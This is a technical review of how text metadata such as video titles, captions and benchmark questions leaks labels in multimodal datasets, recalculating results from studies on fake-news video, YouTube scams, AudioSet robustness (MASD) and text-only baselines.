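Even with these flaws, 41.0 is a high score for titles with their label names removed, about three-quarters of the score for the untouched titles. The experiment is stronger evidence that leakage extends well beyond literal matches than that there is little leakage.

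### Fake news made by a language model

Leakage is harder to judge in fake-news detection, because the title is part of what the model should examine. A news video can be fake because its title misdescribes the footage. The title becomes a shortcut if its wording alone reveals that someone has altered it, since the model can then detect the fake without comparing the title with the footage.

Wang, Qian and Li (2025), in *FMNV*, collected 2,393 videos that news organisations had posted on YouTube and Twitter. They left 893 as they were and turned 1,500 into fakes, in four ways:

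- For 600 videos, ERNIE 4.0, a language model from the Chinese company Baidu, rewrote the title to say something false.
- For 450, the team cut out some of the scenes.
- For 300, ERNIE wrote a new narration on a similar topic, and a speech synthesiser read it out.
- For 150, ERNIE exaggerated the title until it was absurd.

The team's own detection model, which used the title, the frames and a transcript of the soundtrack, had an accuracy of 74.17%. Accuracy fell to 65.00% without titles, 72.50% without frames and 60.00% without the transcript. Removing an input also removed the layers that linked it to the others, so these drops do not exactly measure the information in each input.

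These percentages fit a test set of 240 videos, 90 real and 150 fake, which has the same proportions as the whole dataset. Always answering "fake" would get 150 videos right, or 62.5%. The full model got 178 right. It got 4 fewer without the frames, which could easily be chance, and 22 fewer without the titles. Without the transcript, it did slightly worse than always answering "fake".

Some of the published examples suggest that ERNIE's editing left traces in the titles. It changed a title beginning "A recent hit-and-run incident on Glebe Road" to "Multi-Vehicle Pileup Shuts Down I-95 During Morning Rush Hour, Injuries Reported", which reads like a different newsroom's work. It changed others very little, replacing "London" with "New York" in one title. The team tried to keep the lengths of real and fake titles similar and reviewed the rewritten ones by hand. But every title ERNIE wrote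 belonged to a fake, so any recognisable habit of style would reveal the label.

The scores for each kind of fake make it possible to work out how often the model answered "fake":

| Kind of video | Videos in the test | Model answered "fake" |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 90 | 16 |
| Title rewritten to mislead | 60 | 23 |
| Scenes cut out | 45 | 44 |
| Narration replaced | 30 | 30 |
| Title exaggerated | 15 | 7 |

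The model flagged 40% of the videos with altered titles and 18% of the real ones. It did not learn to recognise any obvious style that ERNIE's titles may have had.

Traces in the soundtrack look more likely. The model detected all 30 replaced narrations, and as with the titles, every narration by ERNIE belonged to a fake video. It also detected 44 of the 45 videos with missing scenes, yet removing the frames barely lowered its overall accuracy. Perhaps cutting the scenes also cut up the narration and left an odd transcript. The 9-point fall without titles is therefore evidence that the model uses them, but it doesn't show that the titles leak the label.

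An earlier dataset from the same university has a design that permits a sharper test. For *Official-NV* (2024), Wang, Chen and colleagues took 2,500 videos from Chinese state news outlets and made four versions of each:

| Version | Title | Frames | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | original | original | true |
| Paraphrased title | rewritten, same meaning | original | true |
| Reversed title | rewritten, different meaning | original | fake |
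| Swapped frames | original | partly from a similar video | fake |

OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrote both the true and the false titles, so its style alone could not identify a fake. This is better than having a language model write only the fakes.

The team's model scored 71.60% with both titles and frames, 68.60% with titles only, and 60.10% with frames only. Titles alone can score at most 75%, because half of the items are pairs of an original and a version with swapped frames. The two have the same title and opposite labels, so a model that sees only titles gets exactly one of them right. To reach 68.60%, the model must have labeled roughly 87% of the rewritten titles correctly without seeing the videos.

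That should be difficult if a false title is wrong only because it doesn't match the footage. The published examples suggest how the model did it. GPT-4o turned "China seeks to build world's largest national park system" into "China aims to dismantle extensive national park network". State media seldom publish headlines like the second one, and a model trained on thousands of their headlines could learn that. Reversing a positive headline tends to produce a negative one, so tone alone may be enough to identify the false title.

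A model that uses only the frames has the same ceiling of 75%. It could spot every swapped frame, call everything else true, and be right about three of the four versions. The full model's 71.60% is below both ceilings, so it could have reached that score without comparing any title with its video, which is what the dataset was meant to test.

### Scam videos on YouTube

In *Beyond Metadata*, Kulsum, Sabir and colleagues (2026) found that text and video gave almost equal scores for detecting scams on YouTube. They merged three existing collections of videos, covering offers of free gift cards, get-rich-quick schemes and fake cryptocurrency bots. Their test set had 449 scams and 1,890 other videos. A model that always answered "not a scam" would be 80.8% accurate, so F1 scores are more useful than accuracy here. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged videos that are scams) and recall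 (the share of scams that the model flags) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A text model given titles and descriptions had an F1 of 76.61%. A video model given only frames had 79.61%, which rose to 80.62% when titles and descriptions were added. When the team also trained the video model on explanations of which YouTube rules a video broke, it reached 82.96%. Adding text to the frames raised the score by only 1 point, compared with 45 points for the food photos of 2015. But the text model was much smaller than the video model, so a stronger text model might have matched or beaten the frames-only score.

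The frames contain a lot of writing. The team reports that scam videos often show web addresses or instructions such as "Link in the Description". When three researchers examined 120 scam videos, they found signs of the scam on screen in all of them, and in the title or description of 103. The text and the frames often contain the same evidence, which would explain why combining them helps so little.

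The labels also favour text-only classifiers. Of the 449 scams in the test set, 339 come from the cryptocurrency collection, which was originally labelled by CryptoScamHunter, a classifier that uses only titles and descriptions. Kulsum and colleagues reviewed the videos it had flagged and relabelled 41 that were not scams, including cooking videos and fishing vlogs. Their review removed false positives but could not add the scams that CryptoScamHunter had missed because their text looked innocent. A text-only score on this test is therefore probably higher than it would be on a random sample of cryptocurrency scams.

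When the team ran CryptoScamHunter on their test set, it found only 31% of the scams, even though it had supposedly flagged three-quarters of them originally. The team may have run a version with different training. Until someone explains the discrepancy, it is hard to say how much the original labelling inflates the 76.61%.

Scammers can also change their titles to avoid detection. The team tested this on 100 scam videos by disguising words, as in "Fr33 G!ftC@rd". These text changes lowered the text model's accuracy by 33% but the combined model's by only 1%.

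## Did title leakage distort the AudioSet robustness study?

Leaking titles raised many of the scores in the 2023 study by McKinzie and colleagues, but they do not explain its main finding on AudioSet. The team gave models the title of each clip along with its sound and video frames, then measured what happened when the inputs at test time differed from those in training. They also proposed a training method that made models cope better with the change, and it helps about as much when no test includes a title. Their results on ImageNet-Captions are harder to interpret, because the text there gives away most of the labels and the published numbers offer no way to leave it out. (The study appeared at the ICML conference under another name, *Robustness in Multimodal Learning under Train-Test Modality Mismatch*.)

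### Forty-nine combinations of inputs

The models have a separate encoder for each modality. An encoder is a network that turns an input into a list of numbers. The team first trained the encoders without labels on 1.74 million AudioSet clips. In the better of their two methods, contrastive learning, the encoders learn to produce similar lists for the sound, frames and title of the same clip, and dissimilar lists for different clips. The encoders started from CLIP, an OpenAI model that had learned to match images with captions.

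Next, the team trained the models to predict labels, using 18,649 labelled clips. A model averages the lists from whichever inputs it receives, so it can run on any of the seven combinations of sound, frames and titles. The team trained one model on each combination and tested each model on all seven, which gave 49 scores in mAP. Only nine of these scores involve no titles in either the labelled training or the test.

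Two numbers summarise each model. Performance, P, is its average score over the seven tests, and robustness, R, is its lowest score:

> P(training inputs) = average of the scores over all test inputs
>
> R(training inputs) = minimum of the scores over all test inputs

For example, the model trained on sound and frames got these scores:

| Test inputs | mAP |
|---|---|
| Frames | 22.5 |
| Sound | 38.4 |
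| Title | 20.8 |
| Sound and frames | 43.7 |
| Sound and title | 41.5 |
| Frames and title | 28.8 |
| All three | 43.9 |

Its P is 34.2 and its R is 20.8, which comes from the test with titles alone. Averaged over all seven models, P is 29.9 and R is 13.8.

A leak affects P more directly than R. Four of the seven tests include titles, so more informative titles raise P. They can raise R only if a test with titles would otherwise have been the worst one. That was true of one of the seven models, the one in the table. Of the other six, four did worst on frames alone and two on sound alone.

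### How a model teaches itself

The team's method for raising R is called Modality Augmented Self-Distillation, or MASD. Distillation normally means training one model to imitate another. In MASD, a model imitates its own predictions from different inputs. For a model whose labelled clips have only frames, it works like this:

1. Train the model to predict labels from the frames.
2. Take a clip without labels and let the model make a prediction from its frames.
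3. Let the same model make a second prediction, from the clip's sound and title.
4. Adjust the model so that the second prediction moves closer to the first.

The training does all of this together, giving equal weight to the labelled clips and the imitation. For AudioSet, the team used 20,000 unlabelled clips. The penalty for a clip is

> −Σ p(label | frames) × log p(label | sound and title)

where the sum runs over the labels. For a given prediction from the frames, the penalty is smallest when the other prediction matches it. The training holds the first prediction fixed, so the model can't reduce the penalty by making its good predictions worse.

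MASD therefore needs clips that have all the modalities, but no extra labels. It raised the average P from 29.9 to 33.5 and the average R from 13.8 to 21.9. The biggest change was in the model trained on sound, whose score on frames alone rose from 5.2 to 20.9. The model trained on all three inputs had no unfamiliar input to learn from, so MASD left it unchanged.

The team also averaged the MASD model's weights with those of a simpler model whose encoders had not changed since pretraining. This technique, WiseFT, raised R a little further, to 22.8.

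### The defence of the titles

McKinzie's team acknowledged that titles and labels are "undoubtedly correlated". They still considered titles reasonable to use because only 25.5% of the training titles mention the label word, the examples they inspected looked like a noisy source of information, and titles cost much less to collect than human labels.

The cost of titles has no bearing on whether they leak. The other two reasons do bear on it, but neither shows that the leak is small. The team described the titles as "rarely" containing the label, although one in four is not especially rare, and they did not publish the matching rule behind the figure. A noisy source can also be very informative, as their own scores show. These are the results for models that had the same inputs in training and testing, without MASD:

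| Inputs | mAP |
|---|---|
| Frames | 25.6 |
| Titles | 31.7 |
| Sound | 39.5 |
| Frames and titles | 36.7 |
| Sound and frames | 43.7 |
| Sound and titles | 47.7 |
| All three | 49.4 |

Titles alone beat frames alone by 6 points and reach 80% of the score for sound, the intended signal. Adding titles to sound raises the score by 8.2 points, about twice as much as adding frames does. The three inputs rank in the same order with the other pretraining method, where frames score 17.7, titles 24.7 and sound 34.4. But with MASD and WiseFT, the lead of titles over frames shrinks to 0.3 points, with titles at 30.3 and frames at 30.0.

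Literal matches probably do not account for all of the 31.7. Suppose that 25.5% of the clips with a rare label have the label word in their titles, and no other clips do. A model that ranks those clips first and the rest at random gets an average precision of a little over 0.255, because each clip with the word in its title contributes a precision of 1 and the others contribute almost nothing. The real titles scored higher, even though some of them presumably contain a label word by accident.

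This comparison is rough. The 25.5% is a share of titles, so a clip with five labels may count as a match when its title names only one of them. That would make the real score even harder to explain by literal matches. But uploaders may name rare sounds more often, and those count heavily in mAP. Retraining on titles without the label words, as Wang and colleagues did for YouTube-8M, would have better shown how much the other words contribute. McKinzie's team did not report such a test.

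The leak most affects the score of 49.4 for all three inputs. That score is 5.7 points higher than the one for sound and frames alone, and the difference comes from reading titles. McKinzie's team noted that the methods they compared it with do not use text.

Their main score of 44.2 is more reliable because the model received only sound and frames in that test. The best earlier result they listed for those inputs was 43.9. Titles still contributed indirectly to the 44.2 score, through pretraining and MASD.

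The team also concluded that models do better with more modalities. The step from two modalities to three always involves titles, so without titles this can only be tested for the step from one to two. It holds for that step, since sound and frames together score 43.7 and the better of the two alone scores 39.5.

### Robustness without titles

The team published all 49 scores for each method, so R can be recalculated without the tests that include titles. The first row below matches the averages the team reported, and the other two are new calculations from their complete table. The last column is for models trained in the ordinary way on about two million labelled clips, roughly 100 times as many as the other models had.

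| Conditions included | R, ordinary training | R, MASD | R, 2 million labelled clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 7 models, all 7 tests | 13.8 | 21.9 | 18.2 |
| All 7 models, 3 tests without titles | 14.1 | 22.3 | 19.4 |
| 3 models trained without title input, 3 tests without titles | 12.7 | 22.0 | 20.9 |

The gain from MASD is 8.1 points with titles and 9.3 points in the strictest version, so the main finding holds. P also rises by similar amounts in both, from 29.9 to 33.5 in the full results and from 27.5 to 31.6 in the strictest version.

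The finding also holds for the team's other pretraining method, masked autoencoding, in which a model learns by reconstructing hidden parts of its input. These models start with a much lower R, but MASD raises it from 3.5 to 12.4 when titles are excluded from the calculation.

McKinzie's team also reported that MASD gave better robustness than training on 100 times as many labels, but this claim looks weaker. MASD leads by 3.7 points in the full results but by only 1.1 points without titles. The table has no error bars, so the 1.1-point lead could easily be chance. MASD still needs far fewer labels, since it reaches this robustness with about 19,000 labelled clips.

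The three models in the strictest calculation did not all benefit:

| Trained on | Worst test without titles | Ordinary training | MASD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames | Sound | 10.3 | 24.3 |
| Sound | Frames | 5.2 | 20.9 |
| Sound and frames | Frames | 22.5 | 20.9 |

The whole gain comes from the models trained on one modality. The model trained on both sound and frames had only titles left to learn from, and its score on frames fell by 1.6 points. MASD therefore helps a model use an input that its labelled clips lacked, but doesn't help a model that trained on two inputs and then loses one.

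The recalculation removes titles from the tests and the labelled training, but not from pretraining or MASD. Pretraining taught the encoders to match sounds and frames with titles, so a title such as "Dogs Barking for 10 Hours" already served as a kind of label. In MASD, the model that had been trained on frames then learned from sound and titles together, so the titles may have affected how well it learned to use the sound.

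Pretraining alone cannot explain the gain, because the models with and without MASD started from the same encoders. It could still make the gain larger. The team pretrained one model on sound and frames without titles, and found that including titles raised average scores by 3.5 to 6 points. But the published robustness results cover only encoders pretrained with titles. Running MASD on the encoders pretrained without them would show how much of the 9.3-point gain remains.

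### A control with no titles in the test

Kinetics-400, a collection of human action clips, provides a second check. McKinzie's team used only its sound and frames. Without MASD, a model trained on frames scored 67.1 on frames and 2.3 on sound. With MASD, it scored 27.4 on sound, nearly matching the 27.5 of a model trained on labelled sound. MASD also raised the sound-trained model's score on frames from 4.9 to 58.4.

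Average R on Kinetics-400 rose from 6.1 to 18.5 when the unlabelled clips came from AudioSet, and to 19.9 when they came from a part of Kinetics the team had set aside. MASD's scores in the complete table imply a third figure, 22.0. The team did not explain the discrepancy, but R at least triples in every version.

The version with unlabelled Kinetics clips is especially useful because those clips had no titles, so titles were absent from both the distillation and the tests. The encoders had still seen AudioSet titles during pretraining, a gap this check shares with the recalculation. Together, the two results make it unlikely that MASD works on AudioSet mainly because titles leak the labels.

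### ImageNet-Captions is a different case

On ImageNet-Captions, the models received a photo, its Flickr text, or both. Here the published numbers disagree. The summary table gives an average R of 58.7 without MASD and 76.0 with it, but the complete results imply 63.8 and 78.8. The figures below are from the complete results, which show the score for every combination:

| Trained on | Method | Photo only | Text only | Both |
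|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | Ordinary | 84.6% | 66.1% | 89.1% |
| Photos | MASD | 84.7% | 82.9% | 92.4% |
| Text | Ordinary | 54.8% | 82.9% | 87.1% |
| Text | MASD | 84.4% | 82.9% | 93.2% |
| Both | Either | 70.5% | 79.4% | 93.9% |

Models given only the text identify the class of 82.9% of the photos, nearly as many as models given only the images. How much of this accuracy comes from reading the class name depends on which text the models received, but McKinzie's team said only that the dataset has "Flickr captions". Fang and colleagues found the class name in about half of the titles and nearly all of the combined texts.

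The score of 82.9% suggests that the text included more than titles. Even if a model correctly classified every photo whose title names the class, it would need to identify about 65% of the others to reach that score, with 999 classes to choose from. That seems unlikely with titles such as "A Phone Call at Night", the title of a payphone photo. If the model also had descriptions and tags, it would mostly have to find the class name among other words. Fang's team also got their best results from the combined text, so it would have been a natural choice.

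MASD raised R by 15 points, but part of this gain came from learning to read the answer in the text. The model trained on photos scored lowest when tested on text alone. With MASD, that score rose from 66.1% to 82.9%, and in most cases the text presumably contained the class name.

The model trained on text improved its score on photos from 54.8% to 84.4%, although it had never seen a photo with an official label. This gain looks more like real photo recognition, but MASD taught the model to recognise photos by training it to match its own predictions from the text. If the text usually names the class, this is close to ordinary training with labels. The result is therefore almost identical to the 84.6% from real labels.

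AudioSet's titles were a poorer substitute for labelled sound. A model trained on titles improved from 16.5 to 29.7 on sound, well below the 39.5 reached with labelled sound. MASD's success on ImageNet-Captions may therefore be weak evidence of how it performs on data whose text seldom names the class.

The results can't be recalculated without the text, because photos would then be the only input and the inputs could no longer differ between training and testing. The team would instead have to repeat the experiment with the class names deleted from the text.

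### When the leaking input goes missing

A leak can also lower robustness, if a model learns to depend on the text and then has to work without it. McKinzie's complete table shows what happens to a single input when a model trains on others alongside it. These scores are for AudioSet without MASD:

| Tested on | Trained on that input alone | Frames added | Sound added | Titles added | All three |
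|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames | 25.6 | – | 22.5 | 23.7 | 18.7 |
| Sound | 39.5 | 38.4 | – | 36.5 | 34.9 |
| Titles | 31.7 | 30.1 | 29.4 | – | 29.0 |

Every added input made the model worse at using the original one by itself. Adding titles lowered the score on sound alone by 3.0 points, while adding frames lowered it by 1.1. But adding titles lowered the score on frames alone by less than adding sound did. In each row, the more informative of the two possible additions caused the larger drop. A leak makes titles more informative, so it probably makes a model rely less on the sound. This pattern comes from only three rows of single runs, so it needs more evidence.

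The loss does not require a leak. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* (Sui, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on text and images with models trained only on text, across 27 combinations of dataset and model design. When the test had no images, the models trained on both did worse than the text-only models in 26 of the 27. Kinetics-400 is an even clearer example because it involves no text. When tested on frames alone, a model trained only on frames scored 67.1, while one trained on frames and sound scored 47.0.

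The model's design matters too. Sui and colleagues found that losing the images usually hurt more when the modalities interact heavily than when the model simply averages the encoders' outputs. McKinzie's contrastive models average the outputs. The masked autoencoders, which share a layer between modalities, lost much more. The autoencoders' score on frames fell from 17.7 after training on frames to 3.8 after training on all three inputs.

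Heavy dependence on text does not prove a leak either. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) tested ten models by corrupting one modality at a time. Corrupting the text lowered accuracy by 22% on average, compared with 7% for vision and at most 1% for audio. A larger drop for text can occur because the text contains the answer, or because it contains information that the task legitimately requires.

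The effect of a known leak is clearest in UPMC Food-101, the dataset of food photos and recipe pages. In *Are Multimodal Transformers Robust to Missing Modality?*, Ma, Ren and colleagues (2022) trained a model called ViLT on photos and text. It scored 91.9% when tested with both, but only 65.9% when they removed the text from 70% of the test items. That is lower than the 71.5% scored by a ViLT trained on photos alone.

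The comparison understates the drop in accuracy because 30% of the items still had their text. If the model got 91.9% of those items right, it must have scored about 55% on the rest. Training with recipe pages therefore made it roughly 16 points worse at recognising food from photos.

Hateful Memes, a dataset on which text and images are about equally informative, showed no such reversal. With 30% of the text left, the model that Ma and colleagues trained on both inputs scored 60.2 there, compared with 56.3 for the one trained on images. (These scores use AUC, multiplied by 100.)

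Methods designed for missing modalities can reduce the damage. In *Robust Multimodal Learning via Cross-Modal Proxy Tokens*, Reza, Patil and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of combining photos and text on UPMC Food-101, including their own method, CMPT. CMPT estimates the missing input's features from the one that remains, and one of the inputs is sometimes hidden during training.

| Method | Both | Text only | Photo only |
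|---|---|---|---|
| FiLM | 87.21% | 85.84% | 4.68% |
| BiGated | 88.87% | 85.79% | 14.20% |
| OGM-GE | 87.54% | 85.17% | 22.35% |
| QMF | 92.87% | 84.13% | 45.74% |
| MLA | 93.33% | 86.47% | 69.60% |
| CMPT | 94.47% | 85.31% | 75.66% |

All six methods score between 84% and 87% when the photo is missing, but between 5% and 76% when the text is missing. A study that removed only photos would find almost no difference between the methods.

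A test that removes only photos could rank the methods' robustness in the wrong order. FiLM would rank first because it loses 1.4 points without the photo, the smallest loss of the six, while CMPT would rank last because it loses 9.2. But FiLM loses so little because it was barely using the photo. On photos alone it scores 4.68%, only a few points above guessing among 101 dishes.

An average over the three tests would also give the leaking text too much influence, since two of the three include it. FiLM would average 59% despite being almost useless without the recipe page. R, the minimum, is 4.68% for FiLM and 75.66% for CMPT. It is a much better summary on this dataset because the leaking text is never the worst input. On ImageNet-Captions, text alone was the worst test for the model trained on photos, so a better R partly reflected better use of the leaking text. Publishing the score for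 every combination, as McKinzie's team did, lets readers tell these cases apart.

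## What can be checked from the text and labels alone?

Researchers can find many leaks using only a list of titles and labels, without downloading any video or sound. The easiest check is to read some of the titles. Counting how often label words appear in the titles takes a short program, and training a model to predict the labels from the text takes some computing time.

### Reading a sample of titles

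The ten random AudioSet titles that McKinzie and colleagues printed include several that an English word search would miss, such as the Polish one about a car horn and "John Lennon - Imagine Goat Edition", whose clip has the labels "Sheep" and "Bleat". The number of titles that match their labels depends on how generous the rule is:

| Rule | Titles it adds | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Title contains the full name of one of its labels | "Traditional Curacao music" (Music) | 1 of 10 |
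| One wrong letter allowed | "A Cappella Pitch Perfect Mashup" (A capella) | 2 of 10 |
| Titles translated into English | "Klakson, który zwala z nóg" (car horn) | 3 of 10 |
| General knowledge allowed | The goat song (Bleat), a delay pedal (Effects unit), a children's song (Music), a programme about the Bloop, a very deep underwater sound (Rumble) | 7 of 10 |

The last row is a matter of judgement, but the same ten titles can clearly support an estimate of either 10% or 70%. The one exact match is also the least useful clue, because 56% of AudioSet clips have the label "Music".

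Even with a fixed rule, ten titles are too few to estimate how often titles contain the label word. McKinzie's team found it in 25.5% of the training titles. If that share holds elsewhere, ten random titles have about a 5% chance (0.745¹⁰) of including no match. One match in ten gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.3% to 45% for the true share.

The number of titles *n* needed for a margin of error *m* is roughly

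> *n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

where *p* is the expected share of matches. With *p* at 25.5%, a margin of 5 percentage points takes 292 titles. If *p* is unknown, the safe choice is 50%, which gives 385 titles for a margin of 5 points and 97 for a margin of 10. At ten seconds per title, 385 titles take about an hour.

That hour is enough to estimate an average over all classes, but it provides almost no information about any single class. Gemmeke and colleagues aimed for at least 50 clips per class in the AudioSet test set. McKinzie's copy of that set had 17,065 clips, so a class with 50 of them would appear about once in a sample of 385.

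Readers also miss leaks that are only correlations. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) argues that people cannot catch such patterns by inspection, because they judge examples one at a time and the pattern exists only across the dataset. That claim is too strong for titles that name the label, but it holds for the rodeo title, which leaks the label "Bang" only if other rodeo clips often have that label too.

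Reading is mainly useful for finding out what a program should look for. The ten titles show that it needs to handle misspellings and other languages. Several of the videos also belong to series: "Delay Pedal Part 2", "NFR Round 8", and a cartoon episode numbered 7. If Part 1 is in the training set with the same labels, a text model can recognise the series name. AudioSet uses different videos for training and testing, but its paper doesn't mention keeping uploaders or series separate.

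### Counting label words

A program can measure literal overlap for the whole dataset and for each class. A reasonable version has seven steps:

1. Convert titles and labels to lower case and remove accents and punctuation. Split labels that list several names, so that "Vehicle horn, car horn, honking" becomes three names.
2. Reduce words to their stems, so that "barking" matches "bark".
3. Add synonyms for each label, for example from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning.
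4. Detect the language of each title and translate it into the language of the labels.
5. Search for each name as a whole word or phrase. Allow one wrong letter in long words only, since otherwise "band" matches "bang".
6. For each class, count the clips with the label, the titles with the name, and the clips with both.
7. Repeat the count after giving each title the labels of a random other clip. This shows how many matches arise by chance.

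The counts in step 6 matter because common labels can dominate the overall figure. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 clips and two of its labels look like this:

| Label | Clips with the label | Titles with the word | Clips with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 5,600 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Clarinet | 50 | 30 | 25 |

Under mAP, which gives each class equal weight, the clarinet titles are a more serious leak than the music titles, even though "Music" contributes 36 times as many matches as "Clarinet". Seeing "clarinet" in a title raises the probability of the label from 0.5% to 83%, while seeing "music" raises it only from 56% to 90%.

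Counts per class can also show that the matching rule is broken. Fang and colleagues searched 14.8 million English captions from Flickr for the names of ImageNet classes, and 47 classes ended up with no photos. These include the guinea pig, the sea lion and the tiger shark, which people surely photograph. The likely cause is that the rule discarded any caption naming more than one class. "Sea lion" contains "lion" and "tiger shark" contains "tiger", which are also ImageNet classes. Hardly anyone would write some of the other names on the list, such as "crane bird".

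Synonyms are worth including in the search, because they raised the ImageNet accuracy of an image classifier that Fang's team trained using the matches as labels from 32.1% to 34.5%. Translation matters less for the team's other dataset, ImageNet-Captions, because 90% of its captions are in English, although the text covers 127 languages. For YouTube-8M, Wang and colleagues discarded non-English titles and keywords, so their overlap figure covers only English text.

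### Three percentages that cannot be ranked

The published overlap figures for YouTube-8M, AudioSet and ImageNet-Captions are about 10%, 25.5% and 94%. It is tempting to read them as a ranking from a small leak to a large one, but each comes from a different calculation:

| Dataset | Figure | What it measures | Text searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube-8M | About 10% | Average share of a video's words that are among its labels | English titles and keywords |
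| AudioSet | 25.5% | Share of titles that mention "the label word", by an unpublished rule | Titles |
| ImageNet-Captions | 93.8% | Share of photos whose text contains the class name | Titles, descriptions and tags together |

The score depends heavily on the rule. A hypothetical video titled "Easy guitar lesson for beginners", with the labels "Guitar" and "Music", scores 20% by the YouTube-8M rule because one of the title's five words is a label. It scores 100% by the ImageNet-Captions rule. By the AudioSet rule, it scores 100% if one matching label is enough and 0% if the title must name both.

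Text length also matters, because longer text is more likely to contain a given word. The combined captions in ImageNet-Captions have a median length of 17 words, and the longest has 4,924. When only titles are used, the share of images whose text contains their label falls from 93.8% to 51.6%. This is the closest comparison to AudioSet's 25.5%, but it is still not a fair one, because an ImageNet photo has one label, while an AudioSet clip has 2.7 on average and so may have more chances to match.

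Even when the overlap is measured carefully, the leak can be larger, because of paraphrases and correlations, or smaller. For example, a music shop might tag all its videos with the name of every instrument it sells. The overlap for those videos would be 100%, but the tags would not indicate which instrument is playing.

### Training models on the text

The accuracy of a text-only baseline reflects every kind of clue that the model can learn, including paraphrases and correlations. Feng and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which the tester keeps one part of the input, removes the rest from both the training and test sets, trains a new model from scratch and tests it.

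The simplest baseline ignores the text and uses only how common each label is. Always answering "Music" gives a correct label for 56% of AudioSet clips, but the same strategy has an mAP of only about 0.6 on a scale of 100. A random ranking scores about a class's share of the clips, so the mAP is roughly the number of labels per clip divided by the number of classes, which is 2.7/485 for the first release of AudioSet. The title-only score of 31.7 in McKinzie's study is therefore about fifty times what label frequencies alone would give.

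The next steps up are models that count words, then models that represent their meaning, then language models trained further on the task. The choice of model can change the result completely. Kiela, Bhooshan and colleagues (2019), in *Supervised Multimodal Bitransformers for Classifying Images and Text*, tested two text models on three datasets. The weaker one represented each word's meaning as a list of numbers and added the lists together, which discards word order. The stronger one was BERT, a language model that Google had released the year before.

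| Dataset | Summed word meanings | BERT | Image alone | BERT and image combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPMC Food-101 (accuracy) | 72.4 | 87.2 | 63.2 | 92.1 |
| MM-IMDB (F1) | 38.1 | 59.9 | 32.5 | 61.6 |
| V-SNLI (accuracy) | 48.6 | 90.1 | 33.8 | 90.4 |

MM-IMDB asks for a film's genres, given its poster and a plot summary. V-SNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and adds a photo of the scene. On V-SNLI, BERT scores 90.1% without the photo, and adding it brings only another 0.3 points. The weaker model scores 48.6% without the photo, compared with 33% for guessing, so someone who tried only that model might overestimate how much the photo matters.

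V-SNLI illustrates a weak model rather than metadata leakage, because the task is about the two sentences themselves. The model that adds up word meanings does badly there because it doesn't separate the words of one sentence from those of the other. On UPMC Food-101, where the text does leak the label, the same weakness lowers the score by 15 points.

An older or simpler method can outperform a newer, more complicated one. On UPMC Food-101, weighted word counts scored 82.06% in 2015, while summed word embeddings scored 72.4% four years later, although the two studies split the data differently.

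A low text-only score can therefore mean that the text contains little information or that the model was bad at extracting it. The model may not handle Polish, or may have had too few clarinet titles to learn from. On YouTube-8M, the score for the same titles ranged from 19.2 to 53.5 depending on the model. It is sensible to run at least two very different models, such as one based on word counts and a fine-tuned multilingual language model, and report the higher score, which is still only a lower limit on what the text reveals about the label.

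### Training on the test set

An ordinary text-only baseline needs a training set, but many recent benchmarks contain only test items, so testers usually give the questions to an existing model without the images. This shows what the model can already answer, but not what it could learn from patterns in the benchmark.

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set" to Expose Exploitable Non-Visual Shortcuts*, proposed a way to measure those patterns. They designed their Test-set Stress-Test for benchmarks that ask questions about images or video, so the text consists of questions and answer options instead of titles. It works like this:

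1. Divide the test questions at random into five groups.
2. Take a language model, Qwen2-7B, and train it on the text and correct answers of four groups, without any images.
3. Test it on the fifth group.
4. Start again with a fresh copy of the model and a different group held out, until every question has a score from a model that did not train on it.
5. Average the scores, and subtract the score that the same model got before any training.

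For a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability the model gives the correct option. For a question with a numerical answer, the score depends on how close the model's answer is to the correct value. The difference in step 5 separates what the model already knew from what it learned from the benchmark. The procedure took 36 minutes on one graphics processor for a benchmark of 5,130 questions.

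| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (distances, sizes and counts in videos of rooms) | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench (positions and counts in images) | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar (questions chosen because they need the image) | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME (general questions about videos) | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU (university-level questions with images) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

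These figures are from the latest version of the paper. The project's website still shows the much larger gains from the first version, 31.4 points for VSI-Bench and 33.3 for CV-Bench. The newer CV-Bench figure is less stable than the VSI-Bench one, and ranged from about 13 to 18 points when the team repeated the test.

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench use questions generated from templates, which makes patterns likely. More than half the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2". When CV-Bench asks which of two objects is closer to the camera, a book is the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that mention one, while a bookcase is never the right answer in the 42 questions that mention one. Dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90 cm in length and hardly vary, so a model can estimate their size without seeing them.

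MMMU shows why the subtraction matters. GPT-4o answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions correctly without images, yet Qwen2-7B learned almost nothing from the test set. GPT-4o probably relied on knowledge from its earlier training, and removing patterns from the questions would not prevent this. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored 24.2 on MMStar and 25.5 on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, so an ordinary test without images would make them look equally safe. Training then added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench.

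Even a model that never trains on the test answers may learn the same patterns from other data. Brown's team generated 10,000 new questions from the VSI-Bench templates, using different rooms, and trained the video model LLaVA-Video-7B on them. Its score rose by 20.4 points with video and 18.8 points without it, so most of the apparent progress in spatial understanding didn't require seeing the video.

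The same test would work for titles, with the model training on titles and labels from four groups of clips. VSI-Bench has several questions about each room, so a model can use what it learns about a room from one question to answer another. Keeping each room's questions in the same group reduced the gain only slightly, from 17.9 to 17.0 points. For a video benchmark, this would mean keeping each uploader or series in one group, so that the model isn't trained on "Part 1" and tested on "Part 2".

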